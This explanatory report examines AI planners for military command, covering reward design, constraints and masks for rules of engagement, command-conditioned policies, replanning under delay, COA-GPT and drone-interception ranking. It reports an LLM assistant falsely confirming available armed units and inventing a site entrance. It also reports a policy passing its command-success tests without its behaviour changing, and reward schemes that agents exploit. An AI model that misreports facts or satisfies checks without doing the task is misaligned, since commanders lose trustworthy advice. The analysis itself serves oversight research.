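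*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a critical review of reward functions for self-driving cars, recommends forms of shaping that provably leave the best policy unchanged. The best-known form adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any score for how promising a situation looks. Apart from the discount, the agent loses by retreating whatever it gained by approaching the goal. In *AGAMOTTO*, by contrast, a decision that takes the squad away from the enemy loses only 0.0008 points, so a step forward followed by a step back gains 0.0012 points overall.

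Selmonaj and colleagues met a related problem when they trained aircraft to escape. One version of the reward gave an aircraft 0.1 points for each step it spent far from its opponents at high speed, up to 30 points in a 300-step battle. An aircraft could therefore be destroyed and still finish with a positive total. Aircraft trained with this reward flew faster, left the permitted area more often and were defeated more often than those trained with penalties alone.

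### Finding the risk in a set of weights

The driving review also describes a way to find out what attitude to risk a set of weights contains. It compares a safe default with a gamble that can succeed or fail, and looks for the probability of success p at which the two are worth the same:

G(default) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(failure)

Here G is the total reward for an outcome. The people responsible can then say whether they would accept the gamble at that probability.

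For the cars, the default was to stay parked, and seven of nine published reward functions gave a higher total to a drive that ended in a crash halfway. Even the most cautious of the nine scored driving above staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the review's estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. These were research projects from 2021 or earlier, so the figures don't describe today's cars, but they show that specialists can publish weights without noticing what the weights imply.

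The same test works for TigerClaw. Suppose that staying west of the wadi scores 0, a successful crossing scores Plan B's 80 points, and a failed one loses eight units and destroys two, for a score of −60. Solving 0 = 80p − 60(1 − p) gives p ≈ 0.43, so with these weights the planner should attack whenever its estimated chance of success is above 43 percent. If the commander wants at least a 70 percent chance first, the penalty for a lost unit has to be about 22 points. Officers can discuss a 70 percent chance of success more easily than the point value of a tank company, which few people could state offhand.

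### Weights that the commander can adjust

One way to let the commander change the weights during an operation is to train a preference-conditioned policy, π(a | s, w), on many different weightings, with the weights w as an extra input. Giving the commander a slider for each weight is not enough if the policy has trained only on the old weights, because it would need retraining, and retraining the TigerClaw agents took days.

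Some reasonable plans are never selected, wherever the commander sets the slider. For example, a Plan C that gets five units across, destroys six and loses three would score 110 − 3w. It beats Plan A only if w is above 15 and Plan B only if w is below 10, so no penalty for a lost unit makes it the best plan. A commander might well want it as a compromise. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) notes that weighted sums cannot always express what a user prefers. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for preference-conditioned policies, reports that these policies are poor at finding compromises of this sort.

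Other formulas can find Plan C. One family ranks plans by their largest shortfall from an ideal result, which here combines Plan A's 140 points of gains with Plan B's single lost unit. If each extra lost unit counts as 10 points, the largest shortfall is 40 for Plan A, 50 for Plan B and 30 for Plan C, so Plan C ranks first. A smoothed version of this formula performed most robustly in *GraphAllocBench* when the trade-offs had this shape.

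An advisory planner can also avoid choosing a formula. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) describes a "decision support scenario" for users whose preferences are unknown or hard to specify. The system works out a set of policies with different trade-offs, and the user picks one. A commander who sees Plans A, B and C side by side, with their expected crossings and losses, can choose C without setting any weights. This suits how officers already compare courses of action, though somebody still has to decide which outcomes to compare.

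### A limit in place of a price

Commanders may find it easier to state a limit than a price. Constrained reinforcement learning separates what the planner should achieve from what it may spend:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]  subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d

The reward r now contains only the gains, such as crossings and enemy losses. The cost c could be 1 for each friendly unit lost, and d is the most that the commander is prepared to lose on average. A standard way to solve the problem combines both parts in a single expression, the Lagrangian:

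L(π, λ) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] − λ ( E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] − d ),  with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ is a penalty per lost unit, like w, except that training finds its value. λ rises while the policy loses more than d units on average and falls while it loses fewer. Suppose the commander allows one lost unit (d = 1), only Plans A and B are available, and λ starts at 10. Ignoring the discount, the policy first settles on Plan A and loses five units, so λ rises. Once λ passes 12.5, Plan B becomes the better choice and losses drop to one, which meets the limit.

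A commander who sets a limit of three units presumably has something like Plan C in mind, which gains 110 points. But a policy that tosses a coin between Plans A and B also loses three units on average and gains 115 points, so it is the better solution to the problem as written, even though it loses five units half the time. A policy that loses nothing in seven battles and all 16 units in the eighth would satisfy an average limit of two.

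An engineer can get closer to what the commander meant by setting the cost c to 1 for any battle in which the force loses more than three units, and to 0 otherwise. Then d = 0.05 means that the planner may lose more than three units in at most one battle in twenty. This limit applies to battles in the simulator, and it carries over to a real operation only as far as simulated losses match real ones.

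### Masks, shields and rules of engagement

Some orders allow no exceptions, even one in twenty. An action mask can enforce these by giving each forbidden action a probability of zero and sharing out the rest:

π′(a | s) = π(a | s) m(s, a) / Σ_b π(b | s) m(s, b)

where m is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one. The mask looks only at the next action. A shield looks further ahead, using a model of what could follow, and blocks an action that would leave no safe way to continue. For example, a column short of fuel may be allowed to advance another kilometre, but after that it could no longer reach the refuelling point. A mask that checks only for permitted ground would let the column go, while a shield would stop it, provided that its model of fuel consumption is right.

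If engineers add the filter only after training, the policy's estimates are still based on the forbidden actions being available later, much as they are based on the commander accepting every recommendation. Training with the filter in place keeps the forbidden actions out of those estimates.

Some rules of engagement, the orders that state when and how a force may fight, suit such filters better than others. A program can enforce a rule if it can observe the rule's conditions. For example, it can block proposals for artillery fire across a boundary, an attack on a listed hospital, or the use of a weapon that a higher headquarters has not released. Enforcement depends on accurate, current data, and a field hospital that opened last night may not be on the list.

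Other rules require interpreting people and circumstances. Whether a group of armed men is about to attack or trying to surrender may depend on a gesture that no sensor captures. The rule of proportionality in the law of armed conflict is even harder to encode. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage depend on the situation, and the law doesn't specify how much of one justifies how much of the other.

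A weight for civilian deaths in the reward function would set an exchange rate between deaths and military gain, so a large enough gain could outweigh any number of deaths. A fixed cap has a different problem. Five expected deaths may be excessive for a minor target, but a cap of five would allow the attack. Software can usefully estimate the harm, rule out plans above a strict ceiling, and show the estimate for every plan that remains. The commander still has to judge the remaining plans and is responsible for that judgement.

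### Examples, comparisons and corrections

A commander may be better at recognising a good plan than at writing down what makes it good. *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Army laboratory hopes to use this ability. People could guide a planner by giving it instructions or demonstrations, correcting its intended actions, rating or comparing its results, and prohibiting certain actions.

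Comparisons can recover a weight that the commander never stated. A common model turns the difference in reward between two plans into the probability of a choice:

P(commander prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(A) − R(B)))

The learner adjusts R to make the commander's actual choices as probable as possible. In the invented example, a commander who prefers Plan B to Plan A must put the penalty for a lost unit, w, above 12.5 points. Suppose they also prefer Plan B to a very cautious plan that gets three units across, destroys three and loses none, for 60 points. Then 90 − w is more than 60, so w is between 12.5 and 30. If the commander prefers Plan C to both A and B, no penalty fits, and the engineers learn that a weighted sum is the wrong form. People contradict themselves, and the formula allows for this by treating each choice as probabilistic.

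Demonstrations can carry information that no one thought to put in the reward. Corbett points out in *AGAMOTTO* that one is always available, because a small-unit leader has already made a plan for the mission. He considers two ways to use it. In generative adversarial imitation learning, a second network learns to distinguish the leader's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns reward when the network classifies its actions as the leader's. This method does not use the mission reward, so the agent tends to copy the plan. In the method he prefers, advantage-weighted actor-critic, the agent copies an action more strongly the higher the critic rates it, with a weight of exp(A/λ), where A is the advantage and λ here sets how selective the copying is. The agent can then start from the leader's plan and improve on it. He has tested neither method in this setting.

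Corrections are the most natural form of guidance during an operation because commanders already make them when they amend recommendations, but they are ambiguous. If the commander refuses a northern route, the reason may be the expected casualties or a radio message about allied troops on that road. A planner that infers concern about casualties when the real reason was the allied troops becomes too cautious everywhere. Madison and colleagues list inferring intentions over long plans among the open problems. They note that most existing methods learn from one person or treat several people as one, which is awkward in a headquarters where the night shift may accept different risks from the day shift. Their paper is a research agenda and does not test whether a planner guided in these ways serves a commander better.

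### Commands as an input

The most direct form of control is to make the order an input to the policy, giving π(a | s, g), where g is the command. The same planner in the same situation should then act differently under "attack" and "defend". In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) built such a policy and tested whether its behavior changed with the command.

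The experiments used MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which workers gather resources, construct buildings and train an army. The policy controls every unit and receives four of 16 possible commands at a time, covering the economy, the army's composition, its posture and the use of workers. During training, the commands came from a prepared schedule or from a second program called the strategist, and no human commander took part.

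Each command has a deadline and a test of success that a program can check. HEAVY, for example, succeeds if at least three new military units appear and at least 75 percent of them are of the heavy type. Training then solves a constrained problem:

maximise the expected game reward  subject to  ρ_c ≥ 0.8 for every command c

where ρ_c is the share of completed attempts at command c that succeed. Every command has its own multiplier, which rises when the success rate falls short. An earlier method, Grounded RL, had measured obedience by how closely the policy copied human demonstrations. Leenders and colleagues needed no demonstrations, and anyone can read their tests of success.

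All 16 success rates ended between 0.75 and 1.00, so by that measure the policy followed every command. The researchers then froze the policy and tested five commands in 134 games against three opponents. They opened each game in the same way, waited until every command was possible, and gave either a standard set of commands or a set that differed in one respect.

| Command | Success rate in training | Quantity measured | Standard commands | With the command |
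|---|---|---|---|---|
| GROW | 0.82 | New workers | 0.91 | 2.23 |
| HEAVY | 0.75 | Heavy units as a share of new army units | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| RANGED | 0.80 | Ranged units as a share of new army units | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| OFFENSE | 0.79 | Army's position, from own base (0) to enemy base (1) | 0.469 | 0.463 |
| HARASS | 0.79 | Share of workers in the enemy half | 0.109 | 0.088 |

GROW, HEAVY and RANGED changed the policy's behavior. OFFENSE did not move the army forward, and HARASS did not send more workers into enemy territory, although both had nearly reached the target in training.

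### Why a satisfied constraint does not prove control

A success rate measures how often the desired behaviour follows the command. Control depends on whether the behaviour would have been different under another command in the same situation:

effect of c = P(behaviour | s, c) − P(behaviour | s, c′)

where c′ is the alternative command. If the behaviour occurs 80 percent of the time whatever the order, the constraint holds and the effect is zero. By the same measure, a commander who orders the sun to rise succeeds every morning.

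Leenders and colleagues trace the failures to the way training collected its evidence. The system issues OFFENSE only once an army exists, and by then the test is often easy to pass. In mid-game situations with six units, the policy passed in all 8 attempts, but it advanced just as far under every other posture command. Shortly after the opening, against one opponent, it passed in none of 8. HARASS requires only that a worker stay in the enemy half for a while, and the policy passed that test in 15 of 22 attempts without sending more workers forward than usual. A command that has no effect also gives the strategist no advantage, so the strategist rarely chooses it, which leaves few attempts that could reveal the fault during training.

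They conclude that the success rate should come from paired experiments like theirs, which compare two commands in the same state. Their evidence comes from one trained policy on one map. Against two of the three opponents, the paired games had already diverged before the command came, because those opponents act partly at random. Even so, the measured effects of OFFENSE and HARASS are so close to zero that the failure in this policy is hard to doubt. It is unknown how often other command-conditioned planners have the same fault.

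The system can also replace an order that it cannot yet carry out. FLANK needs four combat units. With only three, the program substitutes OFFENSE, then returns to FLANK when a fourth unit appears. This is sensible for a game-playing program, but a human commander would need to see the substitution, because they may have wanted to avoid a frontal attack with three units.

A commander who can control the policy can also make it play worse. Against one opponent, switching the order from light to heavy units turned eight wins in eight games into eight losses, because the policy did exactly as ordered. Obedience and playing strength therefore need separate tests. The complete system won significantly more often than an ordinary PPO policy against three of the four strongest opponents, but those wins don't show whether the order to attack worked.

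The paired test is easy to run on an advisory planner because nobody has to carry out the plans. Staff can present the same simulated situation twice, with a different command, weight or limit, and compare the recommendations. They need to choose situations where the change should alter the recommendation. In the invented example, Plan A should stay first when the penalty for a lost unit rises from 5 to 10 points, so an unchanged recommendation there doesn't show whether the planner responds to the penalty. Raising the penalty from 10 to 15 should put Plan B first, and if it doesn't, the planner is not responding to the commander's setting.

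## Producing a plan in the time available

A planner can respond correctly to every setting and still be useless because its proposal arrives too late. Suppose that, in a battle like TigerClaw, a scout sees an enemy reserve set off for a bridge that it will reach in 30 minutes. A friendly tank company four kilometres from the bridge could block it. At 20 km/h the drive takes 12 minutes, so the order has to reach the company within 18 minutes of the sighting. With invented figures, the headquarters might spend that time as follows:

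| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| The scout's report reaches the headquarters | 3 |
| Staff and software update their estimate of the situation | 1 |
| The planner computes options and simulates them | 2 |
| The commander reviews the options and decides | 5 |
| The order reaches the company | 3 |
| Total | 14 |

This leaves four minutes to spare, so the planner could take up to six minutes instead of two. A planner that took two seconds would shorten the cycle only from 14 minutes to about 12, although the commander could use the two minutes saved for a more careful review.

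### Orders that are already on their way

The battle continues during those 14 minutes. If the company is driving away from the bridge, it is almost nine kilometres away when the order arrives. The drive back takes 26 minutes, so the company arrives ten minutes after the enemy. The plan suited the situation in the scout's report, but it was out of date by the time anyone could act on it. Faster computing shortens this delay but cannot remove it, so the planner has to allow for it.

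One way is to add the orders already issued to the planner's state. Suppose that the planner makes one decision a minute, that its next order will take effect at minute t, and that the latest report describes the situation Δ minutes before that. The planner then works from an augmented state:

xₜ = (sₜ₋Δ, aₜ₋Δ, …, aₜ₋₁)

The augmented state combines the last known situation with every order that takes effect between then and minute t. Without these orders, the planner might find the bridge uncovered and propose sending a second company when the first is already on its way. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the augmented state as containing all the information a learner can have at that moment. The augmented state also restores the Markov property, and *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) notes that standard learning algorithms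 therefore work on it unchanged.

The drawback is that the number of possible states grows from |S| to |S| × |A|^Δ, where |S| is the number of situations, |A| the number of possible orders and Δ the delay in steps. The TigerClaw agents with five groups choose among 100,000 combined orders at each step, so with a delay of 14 steps, each situation can come with 10⁷⁰ different histories of orders. A neural network can learn without training on every history, and most real orders continue the previous one, but learning still becomes harder. As *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) formulates the problem, the reward at each step depends on the order now taking effect, not the one the planner has just chosen. The learner therefore has to connect each reward to a decision made much earlier.

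The other way is to predict what the situation will be when the order arrives. The software starts from the last report, applies the orders already issued and simulates the next 14 minutes. Because chance affects the result, it runs the simulation several times to get a range of likely positions. In the example, the prediction would show that the company will be too far away, so the planner could look for another unit.

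Both methods need an accurate list of the orders the commander approved, which may differ from those the planner recommended. Without it, the software will predict that companies are moving to places where nobody sent them. The formula also assumes a constant delay, but a commander may approve one change in a minute and consider another for ten, and jamming can hold up an order indefinitely. Giving every proposal an expiry time partly solves this. In the example, the commander has to approve the order within 15 minutes of the sighting, since it needs three more to reach the company. If the commander hasn't approved it by then, the software should withdraw it.

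### Planning over a moving horizon

A planner can also limit the damage from bad forecasts by committing to only a small part of each plan. In each cycle it looks H steps ahead and chooses the orders that maximise

E[ rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹ rₜ₊ᴴ₋₁ + γᴴ V(sₜ₊ᴴ) ]

The rewards r cover the period up to the horizon, and V estimates the value of the situation at that point. The headquarters issues only the first orders. When new reports arrive, the planner moves the horizon forward and repeats the calculation. Errors in the later part of the plan do less harm because the units have not yet acted on that part.

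The horizon has to be long enough for the task. With a ten-minute horizon, a planner would gain nothing by sending a company to a bridge 12 minutes away unless V assigned a higher value to being on the way there. The general approach predates the Army laboratory's agents. According to Goecks and colleagues, most of the methods in JFACC, a DARPA programme of the late 1990s for managing air battles, continually re-optimised aircraft routes and activities as the situation changed.

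### When to propose a change

Software can recalculate every minute without showing the commander every result. Some event has to trigger a new proposal, and few published systems specify which one. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of one that does. In a running simulation, this assistant used large language models to advise a person guarding a secure site with a drone, a patrol boat and a few other units. Every change in the simulation's event log triggered a new suggestion, except during a lockout period that prevented excessive updates.

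This rule is simple, but it also responds to events that have no bearing on the plan. A more selective system would make a new proposal when an assumption behind the plan fails, for instance because a bridge is down, or when an alternative has become better by more than the change would cost:

V(new plan) − V(current plan) > c

Both values must be calculated from where the units will be when the order arrives. The cost of switching, c, can be high. A company that turns round after ten minutes needs another ten to get back to where it started. Its artillery support, fuel supply and neighbouring units may all depend on the old route, in which case they need new orders too.

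The simulators leave most of this out. The TigerClaw rewards don't penalize changing an order in itself, so an agent can learn to change its orders far more often than a real headquarters could pass them on. Black and Darken's managers avoid this problem by choosing a new objective only after all their surviving units have reached the current one, but they can't respond to a surprise on the way. Goecks and colleagues describe a compromise, a wargaming tool that recommends changes to an existing plan. Its users decide which tasks it may change and set the earliest and latest start time for each.

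Chance can also cause needless changes of plan. Suppose the current plan succeeds in 62 percent of simulated battles and the alternative in 66 percent. With 30 runs of each, the standard error of the difference is about 12 percentage points, three times the difference. The ranking could reverse at the next update even if nothing has happened in the battle. About 1,150 runs of each plan would reduce the standard error to two points.

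Frequent updates also take up the user's attention. Participants in the study by Price and colleagues spent about 20 percent of their time looking at the assistant, and about 25 percent less time watching the simulation than without it. When many threats appeared at once, they investigated 67 percent of them with the assistant and 84 percent without it, though they resolved about the same share either way. The ten participants worked for a defence company, had no military experience and were new to the software, so trained officers might do better. These drops are still a reason to keep proposals few and short.

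### A stored policy or a search

The quickest way to produce an order is to use a policy that engineers trained beforehand. The policy is a neural network that converts the latest observations into an order in a single calculation, which takes a fraction of a second. Training took 44 hours for the first OpSim agent and two weeks for the later one.

A stored policy can respond to changes within the battle it trained on, but it cannot learn about a new weapon or map during an operation. Park and colleagues trained their agent with fixed equipment and terrain, and they expect real operations to differ in weather, enemy strength and the reliability of communications. The network always outputs an order, and just as quickly in an unfamiliar situation, so the typical failure there is a bad order.

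The software searches for a plan by simulating several candidates from the present positions and comparing the results. OpSim, for example, can run the TigerClaw mission 30 times, which Goecks and colleagues note would take 240 hours in real time. Its developers wanted at least 30 runs of one friendly plan against one enemy plan in less than five minutes, which would fit the six minutes available in the bridge example. Park and colleagues later reported 270 runs in just under three seconds. They give the mission's length as five hours, while the 240-hour figure implies eight, but either way OpSim can finish about 90 runs a second.

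Even at that speed, running each of the 100,000 combined orders 30 times would take more than nine hours, and would decide only the first step. A search therefore needs a short list of plans. Testing ten plans against three possible enemy plans, with 30 runs of each pairing, takes 900 runs, or about ten seconds.

Officers can write the short list, or a stored policy can supply the orders it gives the highest probability. Combining the policy with the simulator reduces some of the weaknesses of both methods, because the policy narrows the search and the simulator tests the policy's suggestions in the current situation. Park and colleagues propose a similar next step, in which trained agents would use live snapshots from the Army's command software to recommend friendly plans or generate variants of the enemy's.

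The three-second figure would not hold for such a system if learned policies controlled the units during the runs. At 90 runs a second, a million battles would take about three hours, but the later agent took two weeks to fight roughly that many in training. A plain OpSim run only plays out an existing plan, while in training the network must choose orders at each of about 300 steps per battle and also needs time to learn.

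A search typically fails because the best plan was never on the list, or because the enemy does something nobody entered as an option. The same simulator error can also affect all 900 runs, so their results match and look convincing.

### Training afresh for one mission

The third way is to train a new policy for the mission, on the real terrain and against the expected enemy. Corbett designed AGAMOTTO to do this for small-unit leaders. A leader enters the plan in the Tactical Assault Kit, a map application that US forces already use widely. Software then converts the plan's positions, routes and objectives into a scenario for RIDE, a simulator with three-dimensional models of real training areas. RIDE can play through the leader's plan or train an agent to find a different one.

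Corbett set a six-hour limit for getting a result, because squads and platoons generally have a few hours to plan. He trained the agents on one desktop computer with a single graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 5090. The machine cost $4,000 to $5,000, and he regards it as a reasonable minimum for a unit that cannot rely on cloud computing.

The first function worked. A simulated squad followed a route from the map application through Razish, a mock village at the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, California. A leader could use such a run to estimate how long a move will take, at what range the fighting will start and where casualties are likely. But the simulation is crude. The squad moves in preset formations, and its soldiers cannot scout ahead, take cover inside buildings or call for artillery. The prototype has no vehicles or aircraft.

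The second function did not produce a usable plan. The agents learned with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that also rewards varied behaviour to keep the agent exploring. Early attempts ran for more than eight hours without settling on a policy. With the simulator at 50 times normal speed, the main run took 3.8 hours and its four variations took between 2.6 and 3.5 hours. All five finished within the time limit, but none met the mission's standard of success. Even the variation that killed enemies averaged only one kill out of about ten enemies per battle and a loss of half a soldier.

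Part of the difficulty is that RIDE is slow. At 50 times normal speed, it simulates 300 hours of fighting in six hours of training, while OpSim simulates 240 hours in seconds. OpSim is faster because it treats a whole company or platoon as one unit, whereas RIDE moves individual soldiers over detailed ground. More training time might not have helped these agents, though, since their rewards had already levelled off.

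In *AGAMOTTO*, Corbett concludes that reinforcement learning alone is probably insufficient for real-time planning at this level. He expects training to go faster if it starts from the leader's own plan. Park and colleagues considered a similar start for TigerClaw. They agreed that it could save a great deal of time, but rejected it because they wanted new ideas and it would steer the agent towards a human solution. A leader with six hours to prepare an attack has more reason to accept a human-like plan in exchange for faster training. Corbett does not yet know whether the tool saves leaders any time or effort.

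One algorithm and one kind of attack are too few to rule out fresh training, which has worked elsewhere with more time. In *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, Chance, Pender and colleagues trained agents to play the enemy so that a commander could see how an opponent might respond to a plan. In a simulated air attack on armoured columns, the trained enemy won 91 percent of battles, compared with 27 percent for a human-defined plan. Training and evaluation on a cloud machine with one graphics card took about 16 hours for this scenario and about 35 for a coastal battle. The air battle lasts one hour, so this method suits preparation in the days before an operation but is much too slow once fighting has started.

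| | Time for a new proposal | What it can adapt to | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored policy | A fraction of a second, after hours to weeks of training | New positions and losses in a familiar battle | A bad order in an unfamiliar situation |
| Search with a simulator | Seconds to minutes for a short list | Any change that the simulator can represent | The best plan is missing from the list |
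| Fresh training | About 3 to 4 hours for squads, 16 to 35 for larger battles | A new map, enemy or mission | Training ends too late or settles on a poor plan |

### Drafts from a language model

COA-GPT uses GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, and needs no training for the mission. Goecks and Waytowich gave two versions of GPT-4 a condensed text of Army doctrine, the mission, the location of the bridges and a list of every unit on both sides. Within seconds the model produced several plans, each with a name, a description and a map. The user could choose one and ask for changes in ordinary language, which brought the total time to a few minutes.

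In a 2024 comparison on TigerClaw, each version of COA-GPT produced five plans, and the researchers simulated each plan ten times. Before any human feedback, the text-only version outscored the 2022 reinforcement learning agents, while the version that also received a map image scored about the same as those agents. Two rounds of human feedback raised the average scores and made the results more consistent. However, every plan received the same two prepared instructions, so the experiment tested whether the model could carry out a correction, not how a commander would work with it.

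Goecks and Waytowich present rapid replanning during a mission as a main benefit of COA-GPT, but their comparison did not test it, since each unit kept its first order throughout. The result is also out of date, because the language models were from 2023 and the agents used an older algorithm than the laboratory used in later work.

COA-GPT has since moved from the laboratory to exercises with soldiers, including a July 2026 trial at Fort Irwin during Project Convergence Capstone 6, the Army's largest experiment. According to the Army's announcement on DVIDS, the US military's media service, the platform could shorten planning "from days or hours to seconds". Soldiers can now direct the software by drawing on a shared map, because the programme's manager, Amar Marathe, regards communicating intent to machines across a dispersed team as a major hurdle. The announcement doesn't give measured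 planning times or compare the software's plans with those of a human staff. The "seconds" can only apply to drafting the plan. In the bridge example, an instant draft would still leave 12 minutes for reports, review and sending orders.

The assistant that Price and colleagues tested gives a better idea of how fast language models work during an operation. One model took about two minutes to write an overall plan at the start, and a lighter one used that plan to produce a next step within about ten seconds. The researchers judged most of the suggestions credible. But the assistant confirmed that more armed units were available when there was only one, and it made up a location for the site's main entrance. It had no data on the units' locations, so it could not tell which was closest to a threat.

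These errors are called hallucinations, and military users already train to deal with them. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a wargame at the US Army's Command and General Staff College in which instructors first learned how to limit hallucinations and students practised overriding the software. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) also warns of poor reasoning and cites earlier work recommending these models only as aids to human operators. The models that Price and colleagues used have since been replaced, so their results don't show how often current ones make such mistakes. Drafts still need to be checked, because a language model does not learn by fighting the battle and can produce a well-written plan that would fail.

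### Checking and refining the drafts

A simulator can provide part of that check. *IFPV* tests a language model's drafts against a simulated opponent and feeds the results back into the planning. In its experiments, mission success was 19.4 percent higher and the average cost of an operation was 41.7 percent lower than with a language model that wrote a plan in one step. The comparison supports checking drafts in simulation, but it does not show whether a language model plans better than a policy trained for the same battle.

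Language models have a stronger case than learned planners for producing a first draft in a new situation. When the map or enemy changes, a language model needs a new description, while a learned planner may need days of training. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) also singles out rapid generation as the potential contribution of language models. The case for replacing learned planners during the battle is much weaker, since the 2024 comparison involved no new orders after the start and the 2025 assistant did not measurably improve performance.

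A learned policy could help improve a language model's draft plans by playing the enemy against them. The agents that Chance and colleagues trained could look for weaknesses that a scripted opponent would miss. Engineers would have to prepare such an opponent in advance, using many friendly plans. The friendly side in the coastal battle followed one fixed plan, and an enemy that has learned to beat that plan may be ineffective against another.

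A learned policy could also carry out the draft. The language model could assign a group to a bridge, and the policy could adjust the group's movements as the enemy responds. This might reduce the losses that COA-GPT suffered with its single orders, provided that the policy follows the assignment. Engineers would have to check this separately, because the attack command had no effect in the tests by Leenders and colleagues.

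Such a system could work within the six minutes in the bridge example. A language model could draft ten plans, a filter could remove those that use nonexistent units or forbidden routes, and OpSim, at its reported speed, could complete 900 runs in about ten seconds. The model could then revise the plans that failed, and the software could test them again before the commander saw any. So far, researchers have mostly tested these parts separately.

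## What the planner recommends and how it explains itself

In the bridge example, the software could use its six minutes to produce ten simulated plans and score each one. The commander then has about five minutes to review them and decide. The commander's choices depend on how much of the result the designers show.

| Form of recommendation | What the commander still decides | What the commander does not see |
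|---|---|---|
| One action | Whether to accept, amend or refuse it | The alternatives, and how close they came |
| Ranked list | Which option to take, if any | Options below the cut-off, and the reasons for the order |
| Reduced set of actions | Which of the remaining options to take | The excluded options, and any ranking of the rest |
| Forecast for the commander's own plan | The whole plan | Better plans that nobody in the headquarters thought of |
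| Warning | Whether to respond, and how | What to do about the problem |
| Silence | Everything | Whether the plan is sound or the software has nothing useful to offer |

A single recommended action is the quickest to read, but it hides close calls. If the best plan scores 90 and the next one 89, a small local reason should be enough to choose the second, but the commander can't see that it was close. A ranked list shows the runner-up, but it still needs scores, because the order looks the same whether the third plan scores 88 or 40. Lists also tend to fill up with near-copies. For example, the top five plans may all send the same company to the same bridge by slightly different roads, so the software should group similar plans before it ranks them.

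A forecast is an estimate of how the commander's own plan will turn out. To produce one, the software has to play out the plan in a simulator, as AGAMOTTO did with a squad's route through Razish. The planner's value estimate V(s) won't work here because it assumes that the learned policy makes every later choice.

Warnings based on too few simulation runs can produce frequent false alarms. Suppose the software simulates the current plan again every minute and raises an alarm when fewer than half the runs succeed. If the true probability of success is 60 percent and each update uses 30 fresh runs, about one update in ten will fall below half by chance. The headquarters would get a false alarm roughly every ten minutes and would soon ignore them. With 1,000 runs, such false alarms almost disappear, and OpSim could complete that many plain runs in about 11 seconds.

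### Ranking drones for an operator

Air defence seems a natural use for a ranked list, because there are more targets than weapons. Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, trained a planner for a simulated attack by 50 explosive drones on three zones valued at 2, 5 and 10. Each of the four defending weapons has to turn towards its target, lock on, fire and then recharge for half a second. The planner receives noisy position data and sometimes an inaccurate estimate of a drone's explosive power. At every decision it picks one target for each weapon, and its penalty for each drone that gets through is the drone's explosive power multiplied by the value of the zone.

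Palmas trained the policy with PPO for 80 million steps. An action mask removed drones that the defence had already destroyed or that had hit something from the available actions, and training with the mask converged about ten times faster. Over 500 simulated attacks, average damage was 40.70 percent with the learned policy and 52.14 percent with a hand-written rule. The weapons were locked on a target 66.81 percent of the time with the learned policy, compared with 53.29 percent under the rule.

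The rule scores each drone by its explosive power, its distance from the zones, and the zones' value and size. It has no term for the drone's speed or heading, or for the direction a weapon is already pointing. Some of the learned policy's advantage may therefore come from turning the weapons less, which a better rule could also achieve. The drones follow fixed paths and never react to the defence.

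Palmas intends the planner to give operators scores or ranked target lists that they can approve or change. The experiment involved no operators, and the simulated weapons followed the policy's choices directly. The policy also doesn't score how dangerous each drone is. PPO's actor gives each drone a probability of being chosen, and its critic gives one value for the whole situation. Training keeps raising the probability of the best choice even when another is nearly as good, so two drones with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.03 may be almost equally dangerous. A deep Q-network, such as the one Black and Darken used for their managers, is a better basis for a ranking because it estimates the return of each choice.

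Time is the larger obstacle. The simulated area is 200 metres across, and the fastest drones fly at 30 metres per second, so they could cross it in about seven seconds. Nobody could review four target assignments several times in that time. An operator could set the zone values beforehand or stop the system, but approving individual targets would require detecting the drones much further out.

### Why the best plan can be the wrong advice

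A planner that carries out its own orders can choose a plan that depends on many later steps, because it will take those steps. An adviser cannot count on that. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, describe what happens in practice as a mixture:

π_eff = θ π_alg + (1 − θ) π_base

π_alg is the recommended policy, π_base is the person's usual policy, and θ is the adherence, or the probability that the person follows a recommendation. The effective policy, π_eff, is what the force carries out. It equals π_alg when θ = 1 and π_base when θ = 0.

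Take two new invented plans, A and B, and suppose that the commander has already taken the first step. Plan A sends a company across a river and then needs the artillery to move forward and cover it. It pays 100 points if the commander also follows this second recommendation and nothing otherwise. Plan B holds the near bank and pays 60 points regardless. The expected values are:

Plan A: θ × 100 + (1 − θ) × 0 = 100θ

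Plan B: 60

Plan A is the better recommendation only if θ, the probability that the commander follows a recommendation, is above 0.6. A planner that assumes that commanders always follow its advice recommends A to everyone, so a commander who follows half of its recommendations earns 50 points on average instead of the 60 they would earn if it recommended the other plan.

The threshold rises quickly when a plan needs more steps. If Plan A depended on three further recommendations instead of one, its value would be 100θ³ and θ would have to exceed 0.84. With ten, θ would have to exceed 0.95. The threshold falls if the commander might make the right move anyway. If the commander would bring the artillery forward unprompted 30 percent of the time, Plan A succeeds with probability θ + 0.3(1 − θ) and is the better advice once θ exceeds about 0.43.

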